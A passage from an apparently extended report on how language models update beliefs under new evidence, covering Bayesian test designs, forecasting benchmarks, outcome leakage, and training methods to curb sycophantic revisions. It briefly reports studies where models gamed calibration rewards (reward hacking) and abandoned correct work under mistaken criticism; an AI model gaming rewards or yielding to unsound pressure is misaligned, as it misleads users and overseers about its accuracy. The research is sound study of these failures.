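Only the verdicts after the third round can show a mistake. With the Bayesian prompt, GPT-5 convicted 87.0% of defendants after the first round of the prosecution order and 21.9% after the first round of the defence order, but the evidence presented so far was different, so a perfect reasoner's verdicts would also differ. Conviction rates, like flip rates, can exaggerate a small difference in belief.

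The researchers compare the effect to a primacy bias, in which early evidence counts for too much. They also report that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. On its own, that would suggest the models gave the later evidence too much weight. Weak evidence that still points towards guilt should raise the credence slightly, so the fall is a mistake unless the later evidence favoured the defendant.

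The trials have no known posterior. The researchers estimated one for cases with roughly independent evidence, using strength ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they checked against human ratings. Larger models' credences correlated moderately with these estimates, and smaller models' credences correlated less. Comparing a model's answers to the same evidence in different orders does not require the estimates. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so this test also works on real documents whose likelihoods nobody knows.

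### Two reference answers in poker

Comparing a model's credence with a single reference posterior can show that the credence is wrong, but it may not show which evidence the model neglected. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain therefore calculated two reference posteriors when they tested Llama-3.1-70B at two-player poker. The card-only posterior gives the probability of each kind of hand the opponent might hold, based on the visible cards. The strategy-aware posterior also uses the opponent's actions.

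For example, suppose 20% of possible hands are strong, and the opponent raises with 80% of strong hands and 20% of the others. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is still 0.20 based on the cards alone, but it is 0.50 when the opponent's strategy is taken into account. A model that answers 0.25 has made little use of the raise.

Across 1,084 stated beliefs, the model was slightly closer to the card-only posterior. It gave worthless hands a probability of 17%, while the reference gave them 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Such a model would change its credence about as much after an uninformative action as after an informative one.

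The strategy-aware posterior depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays. A model that made a different assumption could update correctly and still not match this posterior, but that would not explain why its updates were so weakly related to the evidence.

Another reason to use two references is that an agent that chooses its own evidence can update correctly and still do badly because it chose uninformative experiments. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a 2026 study of agents that run simulated scientific experiments, fixes the prior from outside and calculates what a Bayesian should believe given the results the agent collected. As a second reference, it runs a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments.

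### A minimal set of tests

A useful set of tests has to vary the credibility of the source, the direction of the evidence, its order and the number of copies, and it has to include cases where no change is right. The bag world can supply all of these. Suppose the experimenter picks the mostly red bag 80% of the time, so the model starts with a credence of 0.80 in red. It then hears from reporters who have looked into the bag and whose accuracy it knows. The table gives the correct credence in red, along with the results of two bad rules, one that never changes the credence and one that resets it to match the latest report:

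| What varies | What the model is told | Correct | Never change | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | A 60% accurate reporter says blue | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Credibility | An 80% accurate reporter says blue | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Credibility | A 95% accurate reporter says blue | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Direction | An 80% accurate reporter says red | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Order | 80% accurate says blue, then 95% accurate says red | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
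| Order | 95% accurate says red, then 80% accurate says blue | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Duplication | An 80% accurate reporter says blue, and two people forward the report | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Duplication | Three independent 80% accurate reporters say blue | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| No change | A 50% accurate reporter says blue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No change | Someone who questions every answer asks "are you sure?" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
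| Correction | An 80% accurate reporter says blue, then admits to having looked in a different bag | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The resetting rule gets one of the two orders exactly right by luck, so a test with only that order would miss its error. The rule that never updates gets the last three rows right, so the test also needs rows where the belief should change.

Testing bad update rules shows what score a model could get without inference. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this with short sequences of symbols. One of its bad rules ignores the evidence and keeps the prior, so its answers get further from the correct one as evidence accumulates. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) takes a related approach, with a separate test set for each property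 of Bayes' rule, including one in which the evidence is shuffled.

The starting credence should also vary, with some low values to reveal neglect of the prior. Each item needs several runs and a neutral repetition of the question, because credences change between runs without new evidence. The results should show errors in each direction separately, because they can cancel in an average, as they did for Gemma 3 27B. Errors in log-odds are also useful, since percentage points understate errors near 0 and 1.

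If the prompt always states the reporter's accuracy, a model can pass by doing arithmetic. A harder version gives the reporter's track record instead. Suppose the reporter was right in 8 of 10 earlier checks, and every accuracy was equally likely beforehand. By the coin formula, the chance that the next report is right is 9/12, or 0.75. If this reporter says blue, the credence in red should fall from 0.80 to 0.57, rather than to the 0.50 that a stated accuracy of 0.80 would give. With 80 correct checks out of 100, it should fall to 0.51. A model that gives the same answer for both track records has ignored the amount of evidence about the reporter.

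### What an artificial world supplies

All these tests give the model a known likelihood for each piece of evidence, which real questions lack. Nobody can say exactly how often an encyclopedia would print 1933 if a bridge had opened in 1932. A model could pass every item in the table and still reach the wrong credence on a real question, because it could do the arithmetic correctly but treat a careless website as 95% accurate.

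Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its artificial problems as a litmus test, because a model that reasons badly with all the relevant information gives little reason for confidence when some is missing. It also asks for the model's belief separately from its decisions, which helps locate a failure, since a model can calculate the right probability and then act on it badly.

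Even a failed test needs careful interpretation, because a model may handle ordinary sources better than the unfamiliar bags and reporters in the test. Forecasting questions are not artificial in this way, but their outcomes don't establish what the correct credence was beforehand.

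## Testing updates against real outcomes

Researchers can test updates by comparing many forecasts with what happened, even though nobody knows the correct posterior for a real forecasting question. They record a forecast, show the forecaster a dated piece of news, record a second forecast, and score both once the outcome is clear.

### Did the update help?

The simplest measure is the change in Brier score. Suppose good news moves a forecaster from 0.60 to 0.90 on many questions about ceasefires, and 75% of those ceasefires then happen. The average Brier score is 0.21 both before and after the news. The news was informative, but the forecaster gained no accuracy, because 0.90 is as far above 0.75 as 0.60 is below it. Moving to 0.75 would have lowered the score to 0.19. Ignoring the news would also have left the score at 0.21, so the change in score shows whether an update helped but not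 what was wrong with it.

This measure also favours forecasters who start badly. For events that happen 70% of the time, moving from 0.30 to 0.60 improves the score by 0.15. Moving from 0.65 to 0.70 improves it by only 0.0025, even though 0.70 is the better final forecast.

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven models increasingly detailed evidence on 40 questions and measured how far each forecast had moved towards the truth before the last piece of evidence. More movement towards the truth by that point predicted a better final score, and the association was about three times as strong once they controlled for the starting score. They recommend controlling for the first forecast.

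### Was it the right size?

To measure the size of an update, researchers subtract the final forecast from the outcome (1 or 0) and fit a line:

outcome − final forecast = intercept + slope × revision

In the ceasefire example, the average error is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15 and the revision is 0.30, so the error is −0.5 times the revision. Fitting a line of error against revision requires revisions that differ. Suppose bad news also moves forecasts on other questions from 0.40 to 0.10, and 25% of those events happen. For this second group, the average error is 0.15 and the revision is −0.30, so the line through both groups has a slope of −0.5.

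If the first forecasts were calibrated, one plus the slope is the share of the move that was warranted by the news, in this case half. A negative slope means over-updating, and a slope below −1 means the forecasts moved in the wrong direction. A positive slope means under-updating.

Poor first forecasts can distort this result. Suppose irrelevant news moves a forecaster from 0.60 to 0.65 on events that happen 75% of the time. The remaining error of 0.10 is twice the revision of 0.05, which looks like severe under-updating even though the news warranted no change. Researchers should therefore check whether the first forecasts were calibrated, or include them in the regression.

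Economists have long used this test. *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) applied it to Federal Reserve staff forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation up to 2008. Most slopes did not differ significantly from zero. The rest were negative, so smaller revisions would have reduced the error in those cases.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same regression to a language model that predicts the next values in a series of numbers. The paper reports that the model, like people, overreacts most when changes in the series soon fade and least when they last.

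### Does one revision predict the next?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions of a forecast are correlated. By the martingale property, a rational forecaster's past revisions should not predict the next one. The regression is:

revision = intercept + slope × previous revision

Suppose news warrants a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. A forecaster who goes to 0.60 this week and 0.70 next week produces a positive slope when each change is regressed on the previous one, because the first rise predicts the second. One who jumps to 0.90 and then returns to 0.70 produces a negative slope, a sign of oscillation. This test doesn't need outcomes, so researchers can run it before any question resolves.

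In forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had also found that forecasters responded slowly to news, and suggested that they might dislike looking inconsistent when they make large, rapid changes.

Noise can make a rational forecaster look as if it overreacts and oscillates. A forecast that is too high by chance raises the latest revision and lowers both the error (outcome minus forecast) and the next revision. Suppose a model's real revisions have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each stated forecast has independent noise of the same size. Regressing either the error or the next revision on the latest revision will then give a slope of about −0.33, even if the model weighs the news perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by running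 the model several times at each date and using different runs for the two sides of the regression.

Leaving out sudden jumps has the opposite effect. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each week, the probability that it happens within ten weeks starts at 0.40 and falls by 0.03 to 0.05 after each uneventful week, reaching zero after the tenth. Occasional jumps to 1, when the event happens, balance these falls. A researcher who studies only questions that are still open will miss the jumps and may mistake correct forecasts for ones that update too slowly.

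### Coherent forecasts can still be useless

The table applies the three tests to six forecasters who start at 0.50. The news warrants a rise to 0.70 on half of the questions and a fall to 0.30 on the other half. The table shows the forecasts for the first half, and the forecasts for the second half are one minus the values shown. No more news arrives in the following week.

| Forecaster | After the news | A week later | Change in Brier score after the news | Slope of error on revision | Slope of second revision on first |
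|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Updates slowly | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.03 | +1 | +1 |
| Overshoots and returns | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Overshoots and stays | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No revisions | No revisions |
| Moves by coin toss | 0.70 or 0.30 | Same as before | +0.04 | −1 | 0 |

The forecaster that never changes its forecast passes every test of movement and predictability, because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero and the Martingale Score has no drift to detect. But its Brier score stays at 0.25, while the correct forecaster's falls to 0.21.

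The coin-tossing forecaster also passes these tests, because its movement of 0.04 equals the fall in its uncertainty and nobody can predict its revisions. Only a comparison with outcomes shows that the revisions had nothing to do with the news, so tests of coherence also need a test of accuracy.

A method that looks better in theory can also do worse when tested against real outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its probability after each search. When the researchers instead had the model estimate likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule to them, the forecasts were less accurate.

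### Small steps by accurate human forecasters

The largest body of evidence on human forecasters comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 people who forecast up to 481 geopolitical questions. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions could not create a link between the two.

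Forecasters who made frequent, small updates were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent updates. These scores are halved from the study's 0-to-2 scale. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, made about five and changed them by 11 points.

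Small updates were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed little correction, so shrinking updates wouldn't necessarily make people more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the final Brier scores got worse by up to 4%. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. Frequent updating was not associated with the accuracy of first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of accurate last ones.

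Another result is that most groups' forecasts moved more than their fall in uncertainty justified. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite the apparent conflict, because someone who starts out confident and wrong has to move a long way and may still stop too soon. Only the people who made small updates moved by close to the right amount.

Small updates clearly predicted accuracy on questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, which made up 73% of the total. On the rest, the association was a third as strong and not statistically significant, so small updates may work less well when events change suddenly.

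### Language models compared with a human crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) uses human forecasts instead of outcomes as the standard. The researchers took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast. For each new comment on a question, they searched for news from the preceding week and chose the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

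The researchers tested six small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of which had extra training in reasoning. Each model gave one forecast as of the question's opening date and another as of the article's date, with the article's title and headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the community forecast over the same period.

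The models were poor at matching the direction of the community's updates. When they stated their confidence, they matched the direction (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would score 33%. The three reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. On average, every model was further from the community forecast after the news than before it. This can happen when the model moves the wrong way, or when the community moves and the model doesn't.

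The models judged direction better when they weren't asked for a probability. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model was right 49% of the time when asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction by subtracting its two stated probabilities. So the headlines contained some usable information. Giving the two larger reasoning models all the news since the question opened made them worse, and adding the community forecast to the prompt had no measurable benefit.

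Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models update too cautiously, but their figures leave this uncertain. The squared difference between the model's change and the community's doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. A smaller move could also be correct, because in the main test the model saw one headline, while the community had seen everything published since the question opened.

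The researchers also rescaled the community forecasts before the comparison. Under their formula, a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 counts as 0.13, and a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 counts as 0.33. A model whose probabilities matched the community's exactly would therefore seem to overreact to evidence that raises a forecast. The results on the direction of updates are more reliable, because rescaling does not turn a rise into a fall.

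One argument against scoring updates by outcomes is that, on a single question, a model that guesses 100% too early can score better than one that sensibly says 55%. Over many questions, however, the Brier score favours the forecaster whose probabilities match how often events happen. Comparing a model's updates with those of a crowd of human forecasters is less noisy when there are few questions, but it treats the crowd's mistakes as correct and would penalise a model that recognised important news before the crowd did.

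### Agents that follow the news for months

The most detailed evidence on newer systems comes from *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real news and gave AI agents 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. On each simulated day, an agent could search articles published up to that date, revise any forecast and see the answers to questions that had resolved. The questions were open-ended, so the agents had to propose possible answers and give each a probability.

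GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. By the end of the simulation, its top answer was right on 24.8% of questions, compared with 17.9% when no new articles arrived. In a separate test, it answered each question from scratch one day before the question resolved, and was right 31.2% of the time. Revising its forecasts day by day therefore improved accuracy over the 17.9% baseline by about half as much as answering from scratch did.

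The missing half may come from attachment to earlier forecasts, but the model may also have overlooked some questions. It focused on one question at a time in the separate test, whereas in the simulation it had to choose which questions to revisit.

A second experiment gives better evidence of anchoring, or staying too close to a starting figure. Goel and colleagues gave every agent the first forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. No agent then reached the score for making no forecasts, not even those that had done well from their own first forecasts, although they were told that their scores were negative. The news and the number of questions were the same as before, so limited attention alone does not easily explain the result.

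Agents sometimes treated reasons from their own earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident. But all three models tested without their notes did worse than they did with them. When a search found only weak evidence, the notes often helped an agent keep a sensible forecast instead of making a new, less accurate one.

Other studies also find that updates help on average. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), agents with research tools improved their mean Brier score, in the version for questions with several possible answers, from 0.670 on early forecasts to 0.606 on late ones. Agents without tools stayed near 0.769. The improvement per step was about ten times as large when a lot of new evidence had appeared as when little had, so the improvement probably did not come just from asking the agents again.

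Forecasts can become more accurate without becoming much more confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two agents as they researched 126 questions in a simulated prediction market. Their Brier scores improved by about 0.03, while their confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points. These gains show that the research was useful, but not whether the agents changed their forecasts by the right amount.

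### Leaked outcomes

A test can misjudge how well a model updates if the model has access to the outcome. If the training data included the outcome, the model's first forecast will be close to the truth and will hardly change when it reads the news item, which looks like caution. If the news item reveals the outcome, the update will look excellent.

Telling a model to use only information from before a certain date does not remove later outcomes from its weights. Yuan and colleagues gave this instruction and used questions posted after October 2023, but the exact training cutoffs of their models are not public. Testing on events that happened after a known cutoff, or that have not happened yet, is safer.

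Search tools can leak outcomes because websites edit old articles and date filters may let later pages through. Goel and colleagues found problems with the date filters of commercial search services, so they used stored copies of articles and blocked the agents from the web.

Whoever writes the evidence can also leak the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei had a language model write briefings for their 40 questions twice, once with access to the outcomes and once without. When it had access, they told it not to reveal the outcome, and a check found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of the text. Yet the average probability of the actual outcome rose from 0.52 to 0.69 with these briefings, and only to 0.57 with the others. The model may have chosen evidence that favoured the outcome, even where it didn't state the outcome. The briefings written without the outcome may also have contained weaker evidence,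 since the decisive facts sometimes emerged late.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

Someone who writes questions after the events can reveal the answers by choosing what to ask. If a researcher reads that a minister resigned and writes a question about it, the question itself is evidence that the minister resigned. Open-ended questions hide the answer better, but they can still reveal that something happened.

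FutureSim's questions came from published news articles, so they may have favored events that happened over expected events that didn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave probability to answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. That could be a sensible answer in real forecasting, where many expected appointments never happen. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions that people wrote before the outcomes were known, including questions about expected events that never happened.

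The choice of news can cause a similar bias. A test that includes only articles that look important in hindsight will reward overreaction, because those articles may have looked minor at the time. Choosing news by the date of a comment, as in the Metaculus study, avoids using the outcome. But people tend to comment when they think something has changed, so this method may include too little of the routine news that should leave a forecast unchanged.

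### News that nobody rated for credibility

Most tests on real questions treat all news alike, so overreactions and underreactions can cancel out. Suppose a model raises its probability by 0.20 after every favourable article, when a rumour warrants 0.10 and an official announcement warrants 0.30. If rumours and announcements are equally common, the average error and the slope are both zero. The model seems to update perfectly, although it ignores the credibility of the source.

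To detect this, researchers need to have someone who doesn't know the outcomes rate each source's credibility, then fit a separate line for each credibility level. They should also group articles that repeat the same report. One prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes the warning that news coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen".

Asking an AI system for a second forecast right after showing it an article may itself suggest that the forecast should change. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs an agent not to force a change, because "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update". Testers can measure this effect by including irrelevant articles and repeating some questions without any news.

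### Too few resolved questions

Small updates are hard to test because a single outcome is noisy. Suppose a forecaster's moves are all twice as large as they should be, which gives a slope of −0.5. An even chance of a statistically significant result takes roughly 33 independent questions if the moves are about 0.30, as in the ceasefire example, and roughly 300 if they are about 0.10. Accurate human forecasters tend to make moves of about 0.10.

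The number of updates can make a study look larger than it is. The 1,613 pairs in the Metaculus study cover only 203 outcomes, and questions about the same election or war may have related outcomes. Jenkins and Cardei found that the choice of question accounted for 85% of the variation in final Brier scores, while the choice of model accounted for 0.5%. This makes it very hard to compare two models that answered different questions.

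## Training and building systems that update in proportion

Anyone who trains a model to handle contradiction has to choose which contradictions go into the training data. The model's first answer may be right or wrong, and the challenge may give good reason to doubt it (sound) or not (unsound). That makes four cases:

| First answer | Challenge | Proportionate response | What a model may learn from this case alone |
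|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unsound | Keep the answer and about the same confidence | Ignore every challenge |
| Wrong | Sound | Lower confidence, and switch if the evidence is strong enough | Accept every challenge |
| Right | Sound | Lower confidence, although the answer is right | Ignore good evidence |
| Wrong | Unsound | Keep about the same confidence, or check again | Give in to bad arguments |

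The last two rows are a problem for any method that rewards only correct final answers. If a good encyclopedia misprints a date, a model that ignores the entry gets the reward. Over many cases in realistic proportions, trusting good evidence earns more reward than ignoring it, because good evidence usually points to the right answer.

### Training on both sides of an argument

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on the first two rows together. They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns, with several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored well if its answer was right and if it led to more right answers later in the debate. They then trained models to prefer the better of two replies, balancing examples of resisting a wrong argument with examples of accepting a correction.

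They also trained versions on only one kind of example. In the test, half of the challenges argued against a right answer and half corrected a wrong one. The table shows how often two Llama 3.1 models ended with the right answer:

| Training | 8B, wrong challenge | 8B, correction | 70B, wrong challenge | 70B, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
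| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only on resistance made both models reject most corrections. It didn't even make the 70B model better at resisting, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning against persuasion also used only wrong arguments, so it too risks making models reject corrections.

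The trade-off remained in a third model, Mistral-7B. Balanced training raised its resistance from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered its acceptance of corrections from 65.6% to 59.2%.

The trained models seem to have learned to rely on how plausible they find each answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on plausibility works for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It would probably work badly for events after the training data end, when a true correction can seem implausible, as the year 2025 did to Gemini 3.

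The method also gives a model no credit for sensibly lowering its credence without switching answers.

### Imitating an ideal observer

Bayesian teaching trains models in how to update their beliefs. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) uses a five-round flight-booking game. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. There are 624 possible users with different preferences, and the model has to infer the user's preferences from their choices.

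An ideal observer can play this game exactly. It starts with every set of preferences equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends accordingly. The researchers trained three models to imitate its recommendations. For comparison, they trained the same models on the flights that the users really preferred. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights after the first and the fifth round:

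| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal observer's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Random guessing scores 33%, and the ideal observer's score rises from 58% to 81%. The untrained models learned almost nothing from four more rounds of evidence.

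The models learned more from the ideal observer's guesses than from the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. A likely reason is that the evidence so far justified the guesses, while nobody could have worked out the right answer that early. A model that imitates right answers therefore learns to recommend flights that the evidence doesn't yet support.

The skill transferred to other recommendation tasks. On hotels, the Bayes-trained models scored 59% to 66%, compared with 36% to 41% before training. On a shopping task with real products, they scored 69% to 73%, compared with 43% to 59%, although training directly on shopping worked better. Every system was less accurate when tested on choices from 500 people, because people don't always choose according to their stated preferences, but the Bayes-trained models kept improving from round to round. They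 even did better than the ideal observer, which handled inconsistent choices less well.

These tasks all involve inferring preferences from choices. In the training data, users always chose according to their preferences, so the models never had to decide how much to trust a source. Teaching that skill would require an ideal observer that also tracks each source's reliability. Such an observer is easy to compute in artificial worlds like the bags of chips.

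#### What "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" means

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* examines why training on the ideal observer's guesses worked better than training on right answers. Gemma made the same recommendation as the ideal observer in 84% of cases when trained on the guesses and in 69% when trained on right answers.

A model can fall short of the ideal observer because it has poor beliefs about the user or because it uses good beliefs poorly. To separate these, the researchers trained probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity. They then had ordinary code choose the best flight given those beliefs:

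| Gemma trained on | Model's own choice | Code's choice from the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal observer's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Right answers | 69% | 78% |

Using code raised the Bayes-trained model's score by only 2 points, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as it could. Most of the remaining gap came from the beliefs themselves, which is what the phrase in the title refers to. The model trained on right answers had worse beliefs and did not fully use them. However, the probes may measure some beliefs inaccurately, so the Bayes-trained model's actual beliefs could be better than measured.

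The researchers also changed the models' beliefs directly by altering internal activity to represent a different preference. The Bayes-trained model then followed the new belief with a balanced accuracy of 77%, averaged over cases where its recommendation should and should not change. The other model scored 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

When evidence contradicts a model's belief, the model could have learned to combine evidence almost perfectly and still reach a wrong credence because it misjudges how reliable the source is.

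### Rewards for honest probabilities

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains that the expected reward is then highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so the reward trains the model to choose the right answer but not to assign accurate probabilities.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a scoring rule to reward the probability as well. The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as:

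reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the second term is the Brier score. This term makes the average reward highest when the model states its true chance p of being right. That average is p², so the reward also favours the answer more likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest probabilities, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Under the Brier version, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest answer earns 0.36 on average.

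The gains from such rewards can be modest. *SanSi* compared a Brier-based reward with ordinary supervised training in three runs. The reward lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 0.093 to 0.076, while accuracy stayed about the same. Models can also exploit these rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies versions in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence, and reports reward hacking on practical datasets.

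#### From calibration to updating

Calibrated answers to plain questions don't guarantee good updates. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes training on evidence whose correct posterior is known, with this reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct posterior)²

If only the outcome is known, a Brier reward still trains the model toward the correct posterior, but with more noise. The expected penalty is the squared distance between the model's probability and the correct posterior, plus an amount that the model can't influence.

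The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on tables of data, weather descriptions and clinical notes. Rewarding beliefs improved the model's probabilities in all three. Its decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the beliefs, so the model may have learned to go straight from evidence to action.

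Splitting the training examples evenly between the two goals improved performance on both, whether or not the model could see its stated probability when it decided. These gains carried over to decisions with different costs. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each subject and left transfer between subjects to future work.

A model trained with a scoring rule also learns how often challenges are justified in its training data, which may differ from how often they are justified in use. Suppose simulated users in training object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The model should then learn to lower its confidence in an answer from 0.70 to 0.44 after an objection. If real users object to right and wrong answers equally often, the correct confidence is still 0.70. Rewarding accurate probabilities in training can't prevent this error, because 0.44 was accurate for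 the training data.

### Recording confidence before the challenge

A system can also handle contradiction better without further training. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, has a model write a private checklist before it reads the user's reply. The checklist gives the model's confidence in each main claim about its work and the check that supports the claim, such as a passing test. If the user objects vaguely to a claim with a confidence of at least 0.5, the rule is that the model keeps its work and asks what failed. If the objection is specific, the model investigates and changes the work only if it finds an error.

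Bui, who works at Google, tested this on five Gemini models. In one experiment, the models had finished 20 reports or calculations. Fifteen were good, and a simulated user wrongly criticised them. The other five had real faults, which the user pointed out. The totals for the five models show that the timing mattered:

| Method | Good drafts spoiled | Faulty drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
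| Checklist written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Checklist written before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

When the models wrote the checklist afterwards, their assessments had already shifted towards the criticism. The test included only 25 faulty drafts, too few to show whether writing the checklist early made models less open to correction.

A larger test gave models hints about 476 hard academic questions, with half of the hints mistaken and half valid. Prompts telling the models to stand firm helped them resist mistaken hints but also made them reject more valid ones. With checklists, the average of the two success rates, for resisting mistaken hints and accepting valid ones, rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points in each of the four models for which Bui gives figures.

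Bui also found that models reviewing code needed both the checklist and the rule. Models with only the checklist treated any objection as an instruction to change their answer, while those with only the rule had to judge their work from scratch after reading the complaint.

The method preserves the model's first belief, so it works badly when that belief was a guess. In a financial analysis test, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation and kept it even after a helpful hint. In long coding sessions, a mistaken complaint sometimes appeared in a later checklist as if it were a verified fact. The simulated users' mistaken criticisms were also usually brief, whereas real users may mix good and bad points in one message.

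*Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers models abandon and the wrong ones they correct, and reports that the balance depends on how much a model may write before answering. Even an uninformative challenge can help a model correct itself if it has enough space to reason before answering. A rule that blocks changes after such challenges would prevent those corrections, so it is better to let the model recheck its work and revise only if it finds a reason to.

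#### Hiding the first answer

Another option is to have a fresh copy of the model judge the question without seeing the earlier answer. Bui describes one such method, Self-Blinding, in which the copy evaluates a decision before seeing context that might bias it.

Hiding the answer removed Gemma's choice-supportive bias in the latitude experiments but did not remove its overreaction to opposing advice. The copy of the model should therefore also judge the question before it sees the objection. Starting completely afresh would discard useful work, so a sensible compromise is to show the copy the evidence and any completed tests but hide the conclusion the model drew from them.

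### Keeping a credence in a record

A system that gathers evidence over many steps can keep a running record, unlike a checklist, which lasts for one exchange. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests this with an agent that researches questions on the web. After each step, the agent writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

Murphy compared this agent with one that kept the same search history but no such record, using three models and 400 forecasting questions. The record raised overall scores by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, a difference that could be chance.

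Nearly all of the gain came from questions that also had prediction markets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on these questions fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. Its forecasts also varied less between repeated runs, with the standard deviation falling from 0.094 to 0.030. The agent could see the market price, so the record may have helped partly by keeping its forecasts near that price.

A second test examined whether an agent with the record still needed its full history. On 92 questions, the agent scored 75.1 when it kept only its latest record and search result, and 72.7 when it kept everything. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that discarding the history hurt performance.

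In this design, the model still chooses each new probability itself. The record shows the previous one but doesn't ensure that the model changes it by the right amount.

### Letting code do the arithmetic

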